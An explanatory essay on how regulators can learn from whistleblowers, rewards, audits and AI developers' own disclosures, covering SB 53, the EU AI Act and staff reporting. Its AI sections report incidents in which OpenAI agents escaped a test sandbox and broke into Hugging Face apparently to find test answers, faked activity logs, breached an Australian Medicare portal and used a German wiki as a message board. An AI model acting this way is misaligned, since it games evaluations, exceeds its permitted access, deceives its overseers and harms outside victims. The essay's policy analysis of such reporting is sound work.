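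Now suppose a new law cuts the expected cost of retaliation to $20,000, which leads to 30 more true reports and 108 more false ones. The number of violators reported doubles, but the likelihood ratio of a report falls from 10 to 4. Whether the ratio falls depends on who was already close to reporting. If nobody at the innocent firms had a moderate grudge, the same law would raise the ratio to 20.

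A reward can be more selective than protection because the regulator can wait to pay it until investigators confirm the report. Suppose they confirm 60% of true reports and mistakenly confirm 5% of false ones. A $50,000 reward is then worth $30,000 on average to a truthful reporter and $2,500 to a false one, so it attracts only true reports. But a $500,000 reward is worth $25,000 even to a false reporter, which is enough to tempt everyone with a moderate grudge.

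| Policy | True reports | False reports | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a violation after a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or protection | 30 | 27 | 10 | 53% |
| Protection | 60 | 135 | 4 | 31% |
| $50,000 reward if confirmed | 60 | 27 | 20 | 69% |
| $500,000 reward if confirmed | 100 | 135 | 7 | 43% |
| $500,000 reward and a $20,000 fine for false reports | 100 | 27 | 33 | 79% |

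The last row assumes that investigators can disprove half of the false reports. If they could never find out the truth, they would confirm true and false reports equally often, and none of these rewards would be selective.

### How large should a reward be?

In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, Givati (2016) models the personal cost to the whistleblower and the risk of false reports. He finds that paying whistleblowers is better than employing police and investigators when that risk is small. The best reward does not always rise with the personal cost or fall with the risk of false reports. Presumably, a higher personal cost calls for a larger reward until the reward becomes too expensive to be worth offering.

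*Of snitches and riches* (2018) argues that the reward may need to be larger when false reports are more likely to succeed. One reason may be that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. Suppose a firm gains $20,000 by breaking a rule and pays a $100,000 fine if convicted. If courts never convict innocent firms, a 20% chance of conviction is enough to deter it. If they convict 10% of innocent firms, obeying the rule also costs the firm $10,000 on average, so the chance of convicting violators must rise to 30%. To convict more violators, the authorities need more true reports, and they may have to offer larger rewards to get them.

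Fines for false reports can offset the temptation to lie for a large reward. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, another theoretical study, concludes that both rewards and penalties for lying should be larger where retaliation is severe. Courts must also be accurate enough, because honest people will be afraid to report wrongdoing if courts often mistake true reports for false ones. These programmes may therefore fail in countries with weak courts, where people who report wrongdoing often have the least protection.

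### A laboratory test of protection

Legal protection usually does not depend on proof. In the US and Britain, for example, an employee generally needs only a reasonable belief that something was wrong. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested the effects of such a rule in a laboratory experiment with 648 people, most of them students in Hamburg.

An employer decided whether to break a rule. Breaking it gained him 50 points but harmed a third person. An employee saw what he did and could report him, truthfully or falsely. A prosecutor saw only whether there was a report and decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee unless she had protection. Half of the employees were less productive than their replacements would be, so employers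 had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they had reported anything.

The table compares three versions of the game.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports | Protection only if the investigation finds misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-productivity employees who reported a guilty employer | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| High-productivity employees who reported a guilty employer | 64% | 89% | 80% |
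| Low-productivity employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| High-productivity employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

Protection for anyone who reported roughly doubled the number of reports, but it also gave low-productivity employees a way to keep their jobs by accusing innocent employers. The figures imply that employees were about 3.7 times as likely to report a guilty employer as an innocent one without protection, and about 1.5 times as likely with it. Employees reported more of the misconduct, but prosecutors ignored more reports, so 38% of misconduct went undetected with protection, compared with 29% without it. Protection did not reduce misconduct either.

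The prosecutors had some reason to be sceptical. Compared with doing nothing, a prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one, so investigating was worthwhile only if the report was at least two-thirds likely to be true. Without protection, 71% of reports were true, which is above that threshold. With protection, 58% were true, which is below it.

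But false reports cannot be the whole explanation. When protection depended on the investigation finding misconduct, reports were slightly more reliable than with no protection, yet prosecutors still investigated only 79% of them. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest the prosecutors may have underestimated how informative reports were. If so, a regulator could lose the benefits of a good law by assuming that protected employees report mainly to save their jobs.

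Requiring proof of misconduct worked well partly because the investigation settled the matter at once. In practice an employee may wait years. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention Brigitte Heinisch, a German geriatric nurse who had truthfully reported her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour.

The experiment probably exaggerates the number of false reports, since a false accuser outside the laboratory may lose friends and future jobs. Less reliable reports also do not necessarily mean more misconduct. In another pair of games, where replacements were no more productive than the low-productivity employees, protection lowered the likelihood ratio from about 9 to 1.7, but misconduct fell from about 47% to 35%. This result calls for some caution because the fall was statistically significant only among employers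 with low-productivity employees, and the chance of getting caught hardly changed.

### Who exposes fraud, and does money matter?

In the field, researchers can rarely see which reports are false or how much misconduct stays hidden. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started from shareholder lawsuits, removed cases that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, in 7%.

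Money seems to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a whistleblower can receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for several other differences between industries. But they found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees had any effect.

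These figures suggest that rewards bring in more true reports. They cannot show whether rewards make the average report truer, because the sample leaves out accusations that came to nothing.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to answering that question. The researchers examined more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals-court decisions increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain, but only in certain parts of the country and at different times. The researchers could therefore compare courts bound by these decisions with other courts, before and after each decision.

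Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5% longer. The share of cases it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. If the larger rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, both shares should have fallen. But a settlement does not prove that a claim was true. The same decisions also increased whistleblowers' bargaining power or the money at stake, so firms may have become more willing to settle weak cases too.

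The programme's design may also deter false reports. A whistleblower has to file a lawsuit and, if the Justice Department declines to join, either drop it or continue without the government's help. This should discourage people who know their evidence is weak.

### What reporting costs the reporter

Retaliation is common even when the law offers a reward. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82% of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. In the lawsuits Dey and colleagues studied, more than a third of employees said their firm had fired them, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation.

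Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex, similar age and similar position. They estimated that whistleblowers' long-term income was about $6,500 a year lower and their expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 21 years of lost income, ignoring interest. However, they measured income by the median for the whistleblower's neighbourhood, so someone who lost her salary but kept her house would appear to have lost nothing. An average reward is also a poor measure of the risk one person takes, since she may win nothing.

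Unemployment benefits make losing a job less damaging, so they offer another way to study whether the threat of retaliation deters reports. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that large increases in these benefits led to more complaints about workplace safety, and that regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects came mainly from firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. An earlier summary of the research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%.

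The additional violations are good evidence that some of the new complaints were true. The average complaint became more reliable only if violations rose by a larger percentage than complaints did. Benefits seem to have encouraged people to speak up, whereas Dyck and colleagues found no effect from legal protection. One possible reason is that an employee can count on a benefit payment more easily than on winning a case against her employer. Mechtenberg and colleagues report that the US agency that handles many such cases dismissed 56% of those it decided between 2006 and 2016.

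### What share of tips is useful?

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, so the number of tips is a poor measure of how many people know about wrongdoing.

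In the same year, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in 31 cases and denied awards to 275. It does not say what share of tips proved useful. That share can't be estimated by dividing the 48 recipients by the roughly 15,000 tips from everyone else, which gives 0.3%, because awards often come years after the tip and a tip can be useful without earning one. For example, one whistleblower helped SEC staff understand complicated transactions and saved them a lot of time, but received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money. But the SEC denied some claims because its staff had never used the information.

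Awards fell sharply from the previous year, when 47 people shared over $255 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, an article on the advocacy site Whistleblower Network News, reports that the SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. A few large cases can greatly change the totals, so the fall does not show that tips have become less reliable. But if potential whistleblowers expect smaller rewards, those with a job to lose will probably be the first to stay silent, while people who send thousands of tips presumably have other motives.

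### Can incentives replace honesty?

All these rewards and penalties depend on someone finding out whether a report was true, and that person may also be biased or corrupt. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, asks whether a society could still learn the truth if none of its investigators cared about it. He calls people non-ethical if their preferences do not depend on the fact in question, as with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

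Suppose an athlete gives two blood samples, and two laboratories test them one after the other for a banned drug. The second laboratory has the only sample left, so nobody can check its result. It will report whichever result benefits it, and if neither does, it will skip the test to save the cost. Its report therefore doesn't depend on what is in the blood. The first laboratory knows this, and any reward or punishment it receives can depend only on the two reports, so it has no reason to run an honest test either.

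More samples do not solve the problem. With 1,000 samples and 1,000 laboratories, the last laboratory has no reason to be honest, so the one before it has none either, and so on back to the first, with the result that nobody tests anything. Strulovici proves that if the supply of evidence has any upper limit, no system of rewards and punishments can make even one report slightly informative. With some further assumptions, the result also covers witnesses who learned something without investigating.

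The result holds only if investigators do not care about the truth, the evidence can run out, the truth never becomes public in some other way, and investigators report one after another. Strulovici argues that societies must escape at least one of these conditions to learn the truth, not that they cannot learn it in practice.

On some questions, investigators can always gather more evidence. Anyone can recheck a mathematical proof, and physicists can measure the mass of another electron. Rewards can then produce true reports even if nobody cares about the truth, because later findings can show who was right. The payments have to reflect how surprising a report was. If everyone is already 95% sure of an answer, an investigator who reports the opposite should receive a large reward if later work supports him and only a mild punishment if it does not.

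Crimes usually leave limited evidence, and people may destroy it. Strulovici gives the example of the 1933 fire in the German parliament building, which the Nazis blamed on communists. The man convicted of starting it was beheaded in 1934, and most of the Nazi stormtroopers who may have been involved died in a purge. Fritz Tobias, a historian who argued that the convicted man had acted alone, kept a stormtrooper's contrary statement in his files until he died. That statement now seems to be the strongest evidence of Nazi involvement, and nobody can question the man who made it.

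Another option is to have the laboratories report at the same time and pay them for agreeing. This has the same weakness as peer prediction, since they could agree without testing anything. Whoever runs the scheme could also tell them what to say, so someone would have to check that person too.

Adding inspectors to check other inspectors creates a different problem, because an inspector who discovers wrongdoing can sell his silence. Suppose a guilty official faces a fine of 10. His inspector must receive more than 10 for exposing him, or the two could agree on a bribe. That reward tempts the inspector to make false accusations. If a second inspector would catch a false accusation half the time, the punishment for making one must be more than 20. The second inspector must then receive more than 20 for exposing the first. The required reward doubles with each additional inspector, so the tenth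 would have to receive more than 5,000.

A few honest people can be enough to prevent this collapse. Suppose a blood test costs the first laboratory 1 unit, both results are equally likely beforehand, and the laboratory receives a reward if the second one agrees with it. If the second laboratory is certain to be honest, testing raises the chance of agreement from 50% to 100%, so any reward above 2 units makes the test worthwhile. If the second laboratory has only a 5% chance of being honest, testing raises the chance of agreement by 2.5 percentage points, but a reward above 40 units still makes the test worthwhile.

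There is good evidence that some people care about the truth. In Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment, high-productivity employees without protection had a 30% chance of dismissal if they reported their employer and a 1% chance if they did not. They still reported 64% of guilty employers, but only 14% of innocent ones.

Others must also believe that honest people exist. If everyone thinks the second laboratory is corrupt, nobody will use its findings to reward or punish the first, even if the second tests every sample carefully. The first laboratory can then go back to reporting whatever suits it.

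## What can a regulator learn from AI developers' own reports?

An AI developer that reports on its own systems may have to report evidence against itself. A company such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, chooses the tests for a new AI model (the trained program behind such a product), sees the results first, and may hold the only record of what went wrong. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended that California "trust but verify". Developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) would disclose the risks they find, and outsiders would check the disclosures.

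### What outsiders can check

Developers' reports range from documents that anyone can compare with later events to statements that nobody outside the company can test.

| Report | What an outsider can check | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: how the company will look for dangerous abilities and respond to them | Whether it exists, how it has changed, and whether other published documents are consistent with it | Whether staff follow it |
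| Test results | Results for released models, by repeating the tests | Results for unreleased models, and tests the company left out |
| Incident notice | Damage that left traces in a victim's records | Incidents without an outside victim, and when the company found out |
| Summary of risks from models in use inside the company | Very little | Almost everything |

Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Published frameworks make such challenges possible. But California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives these developers a reason to make their next frameworks vaguer.

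### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of its catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

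All the companies the law covers must notify the office within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
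- death or injury after the developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

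The European Union's AI Act (2024) similarly requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, which gives it a way to check developers' reports.

According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

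### When does hiding an incident pay?

A developer that cares only about money will report truthfully if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from hiding

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion would gain $50 million by hiding an incident, perhaps because it could then release a model on time.

| Law | Maximum fine | Probability of detection needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
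| California | $1 million per violation | No probability is high enough |
| New York, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No probability is high enough |
| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (here $600 million) | More than about 8% |

A California prosecutor might count the missing notice, a misleading statement and a breach of the company's framework as three violations, but it would take more than 50 to cancel the gain. The European figure assumes the maximum fine. If the developer expects to pay only a tenth of that, the probability of detection must exceed 83%.

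The laws also differ in which false statements they punish. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk to any audience, including in blog posts, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It covers exaggerated dangers as well as false reassurances. The EU's 3% fine applies to misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests and to breaches of the Act's duties, but not to a misleading blog post by itself. However, the Commission can formally ask a developer to support a public claim, and can then fine the developer if the answer is misleading.

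Customers and investors may punish a developer more than the state does. If the chance of exposure is 10% and the fine is $1 million, the developer in the example will be honest if it expects exposure to cost more than $499 million in lost business. That is about 2.5% of a year's turnover, so the risk to its reputation could plausibly deter concealment even when the fine does not.

Reputation can also punish honest companies. KQED's July 2026 article *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Other developers may have had such failures too. If customers treat silence as good news, the companies that disclose least will look safest. Unravelling, which forces companies to disclose bad news when everyone knows that the evidence exists, cannot correct this because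 outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose.

### The attack that the victim announced

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were working as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each one. They escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

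Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test and disclosed this days later. OpenAI thereby identified the attacker, but the break-in was already public, and Hugging Face had records that investigators might have traced to OpenAI.

SB 53 did not prompt the disclosure. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

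The law's clause on deception makes this less clear than it seems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in late August, after the hearing, that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The clause excludes only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking, though KQED described the law as excluding that kind of evaluation. The state would still have had to decide that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so Snow's conclusion may be right. But if a developer can decide privately that its case falls below the threshold, the state may never learn that there was a doubtful case.

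Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's confidential portal, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. Under SB 53, Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. In this case the victim knew of the break-in before the developer had connected it to the developer's own test, so Cal OES could easily give priority to the developer's report even though the victim could have reported sooner.

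### The breach that the victim had missed

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

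| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the security flaw | 88 |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the breach before notifying the government. A 15-day limit would have required a notice by 27 August. The company emailed an address for tips from the public, and the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email, so the government was responsible for some of the delay.

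Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he conceded that giving partial information sooner would have been better. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Australian breaches during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack.

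The Medicare notice was late and badly addressed, but it is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face. In it, OpenAI told a victim about a breach the victim had missed and might never have found. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had not already been under scrutiny because of Hugging Face.

Nolan (2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*), however, reported that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about another incident, in which its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after a Reuters story about it. The company said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Outside researchers then told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*) that the agents had reached other sites too.

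A regulator could use incidents that outsiders discover independently to estimate what share of its incidents a developer reports. If outsiders found 20 incidents and the developer had already reported 12 of them, the estimate would be 60%. The true share would probably be lower, because a developer has more reason to report an incident that somebody else is likely to find.

### The cost of looking

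A developer can report only what it has found, and searching is expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, to search old records for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches avoids this expense without missing a deadline.

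A duty to monitor would reduce this advantage. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring while companies train and test their models. Even when no incident had come to light, the regulator could then check, for example, whether a company kept its logs and how many it examined.

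### Do admissions say more than reassurances?

People often believe admissions more readily than reassurances, since few people would invent something that harms them. OpenAI's statements about the cyber risk from its model GPT-6 Astra seem to be such admissions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" abilities under its safety framework. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

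A developer's admission that its model is dangerous is stronger evidence the less often the developer would make it falsely. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the developer of a dangerous model would admit the danger 80% of the time. A developer that does not admit danger says that its model is safe.

| How often the developer would call a safe model dangerous | Probability of danger after an admission | Probability of danger after a reassurance |
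|---|---|---|
| 5% (an admission only hurts it) | 87% | 8% |
| 40% (an admission also helps it) | 46% | 13% |

In the first row, an admission multiplies the odds of danger by 16, while a reassurance multiplies the odds of safety by 4.75. The admission is the stronger evidence, as is usually assumed. In the second row, where the developer gains by sounding dangerous, the figures are 2 for an admission and 3 for a reassurance, so the reassurance is the stronger evidence.

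OpenAI had several possible reasons to overstate the danger. A model that can break into well-protected systems is also an impressive product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed and, in the next sentence, as its first to reach the Critical level. A warning can also protect a company from blame if something goes wrong.

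Fear of AI may lead to rules that hurt smaller developers more than large ones. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stricter rules OpenAI wanted could create a "moat" around established developers. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that large firms could absorb the costs of regulation but young companies often could not. Kimura added that the rules might still be necessary.

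On the other hand, OpenAI made some real sacrifices. It limited access to Astra's strongest cyber tools and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), warned that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the risks from Astra and the Hugging Face attack to the need for stronger safeguards throughout training. It also says that tighter security caused great cost and delay to the company's research, though this is again OpenAI's own account. However, Astra came out only 27 days after the first warning. The sacrifices make it unlikely that OpenAI invented the danger, but it could still have exaggerated the danger of a model that was close to the threshold.

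The regulator also needs to know whether the safeguards work, and a developer's admission that its model is dangerous does little to show that. After stating that Astra was dangerous, OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections. A company with weak protections would probably say the same. To test both claims, the regulator would need evaluators who could try to defeat the safeguards and also examine the model with them switched off.

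### Who should choose the evaluators?

OpenAI allowed two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Fortune (September 2026). Mission Local reports that their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. They could therefore establish a good deal about what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier.

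Evaluators who depend on a developer for access have a reason to accept such limits, even if they are honest about what they see. Auditors who also depend on the company for their income may have a reason to lie. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves.

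*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers made several changes at once. They randomly assigned auditors to factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

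Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The repeated measurements indicated that 59% did. If every reported violation was real, 52 of every 93 factories with a clean report were breaking the limit, so a clean report lowered the probability of a violation only from 59% to 56%.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to hear about it. Auditing firms that worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

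For AI audits, the experiment suggests that a regulator should choose the auditors, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. California nearly required annual outside audits in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. The value of Illinois's audits will depend heavily on who selects and pays the auditors.

Some of this is harder with AI than with smokestack emissions. Few organisations have the skills to evaluate a frontier model, so there may be few evaluators to assign at random, and many of them hope to work with the same developers again. Most dangerous abilities also have no agreed limit, so an auditor has more room to reach a convenient judgement than one who reads a meter.

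Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for months, could see more than a six-day visit allows, including early warnings, abandoned tests and arguments over whether an incident was serious enough to report. But they would get to know the staff and rely on them for daily help, so the regulator would have even more reason to rotate the evaluators and check their work.

AI tests could be easier to repeat than the tests in Gujarat, where the smoke had gone by the time a second engineer arrived, because a developer can store the exact version of a model along with its logs. If an evaluator falsified a fifth of the results, a second team that repeated ten tests chosen at random would find at least one false result about 89% of the time. The company must not be able to choose which tests are repeated, and repeating them cannot reveal a dangerous ability that the original tests did not cover.

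## What can a regulator learn from AI company staff?

An auditor can repeat the tests that an AI developer reported, but the developer's staff may know about tests that were abandoned or left out of the report. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, most of what outsiders learn about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves. Employees who speak without permission are one of the few other sources.

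AI staff differ from most workers in ways that affect how much a regulator can learn from their reports. Only a few people may know about a test result, so the company has few suspects if somebody reports it. Employees often hold company shares, which they may lose if they speak out and which may fall in value if people believe them. Many of the risks they worry about also come from conduct that is legal. For example, a company may break no law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy, although California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

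Employees who own shares in their company are biased against accusing it, because they lose money if people believe them. Their accusations are therefore more convincing than a neutral colleague's, as with the loyal deputy in the first section, and their silence is weaker evidence that all is well. The bias may reverse once an employee has left for a competitor.

### The price of speaking

In 2024 OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. He refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that people who refused to sign would lose all their shares, and that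 the agreement forbade those who signed from telling anyone they had done so, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, since few people would risk $2 million for the right to say things they did not believe. Like other costly signals, it does not show that he was right. He was also protecting his freedom to criticise OpenAI in general, so his refusal does not support any particular claim about its models.

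The secret agreements also made it harder to interpret the silence of other people who left. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem, and ten employees leave without saying anything. If each would speak publicly about a real problem 20% of the time, and nobody would invent one, their silence lowers the probability to about 10%. If an agreement cuts that 20% to 2%, their silence lowers the probability only to about 45%, but an outsider who did not know about the agreement would still estimate 10%.

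### Thirteen signatures

In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They also warned that uncontrolled AI could lead to human extinction.

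Signing a joint letter is probably safer than speaking alone, since a company that punishes 13 people will attract more attention than one that punishes a single critic. But a signature that carries less risk is weaker evidence that the person strongly believes the claim. A regulator also can't treat the signatures as independent reports, because the signatories all endorsed the same text and may have influenced one another.

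The letter is better evidence about the confidentiality agreements than about extinction. Former employees knew first-hand what their employers had asked them to sign, and a regulator could check by obtaining a copy. The warning about extinction is a forecast, and the signatures show that 13 well-informed people took the danger seriously, but not that they had seen something outsiders had missed. To learn about a particular company, a regulator would have to ask each signatory separately what she had seen there.

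A dismissal can be even harder to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, note that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal is retaliation. Her former colleagues may keep quiet whichever account is true.

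### Whom the law protects

California has long protected employees who report violations of the law to a government agency or to their managers. SB 53 gave developers new duties, so their employees now have more violations to report. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law now protects any employee who tells the authorities, for example, that a large developer has misled the public about catastrophic risk or failed to report a serious incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the claim.

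When a reported danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also come from a risk that meets the law's high threshold for a catastrophe.

Critics say this protects too few people. The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts also covered contractors and board members, and that last-minute amendments excluded thousands of workers. The Institute for Law & AI reads the definition more broadly and thinks it probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety. A court may have to settle the question, and until it does, employees have to decide whether to speak without knowing whether they are protected. Companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in models, but on either reading contractors have no protection unless a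 court treats them as employees.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's general rule | All employees | Violations of the law, including SB 53 |
| SB 53's extra protection | Covered employees | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, even if no law is broken |
| New York's general rule | Employees and contractors | Violations of the law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
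| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to deal with a specific danger |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the US bill in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill offers no rewards. Existing federal law leaves large gaps. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers publicly traded companies and some of their subsidiaries, and according to the National Law Review, it protects only reports about certain kinds of misconduct, such as fraud.

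In the European Union, the AI Act builds on a general Whistleblower Directive and lets people complain about violations to a market surveillance authority, a public body that enforces the rules. Unlike California's law, the Directive also protects whistleblowers' family members. Such protection could matter around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a campaign group, says the Directive sets deadlines of seven days and three months for responding to reports. The EU's AI Office also has its own reporting channel.

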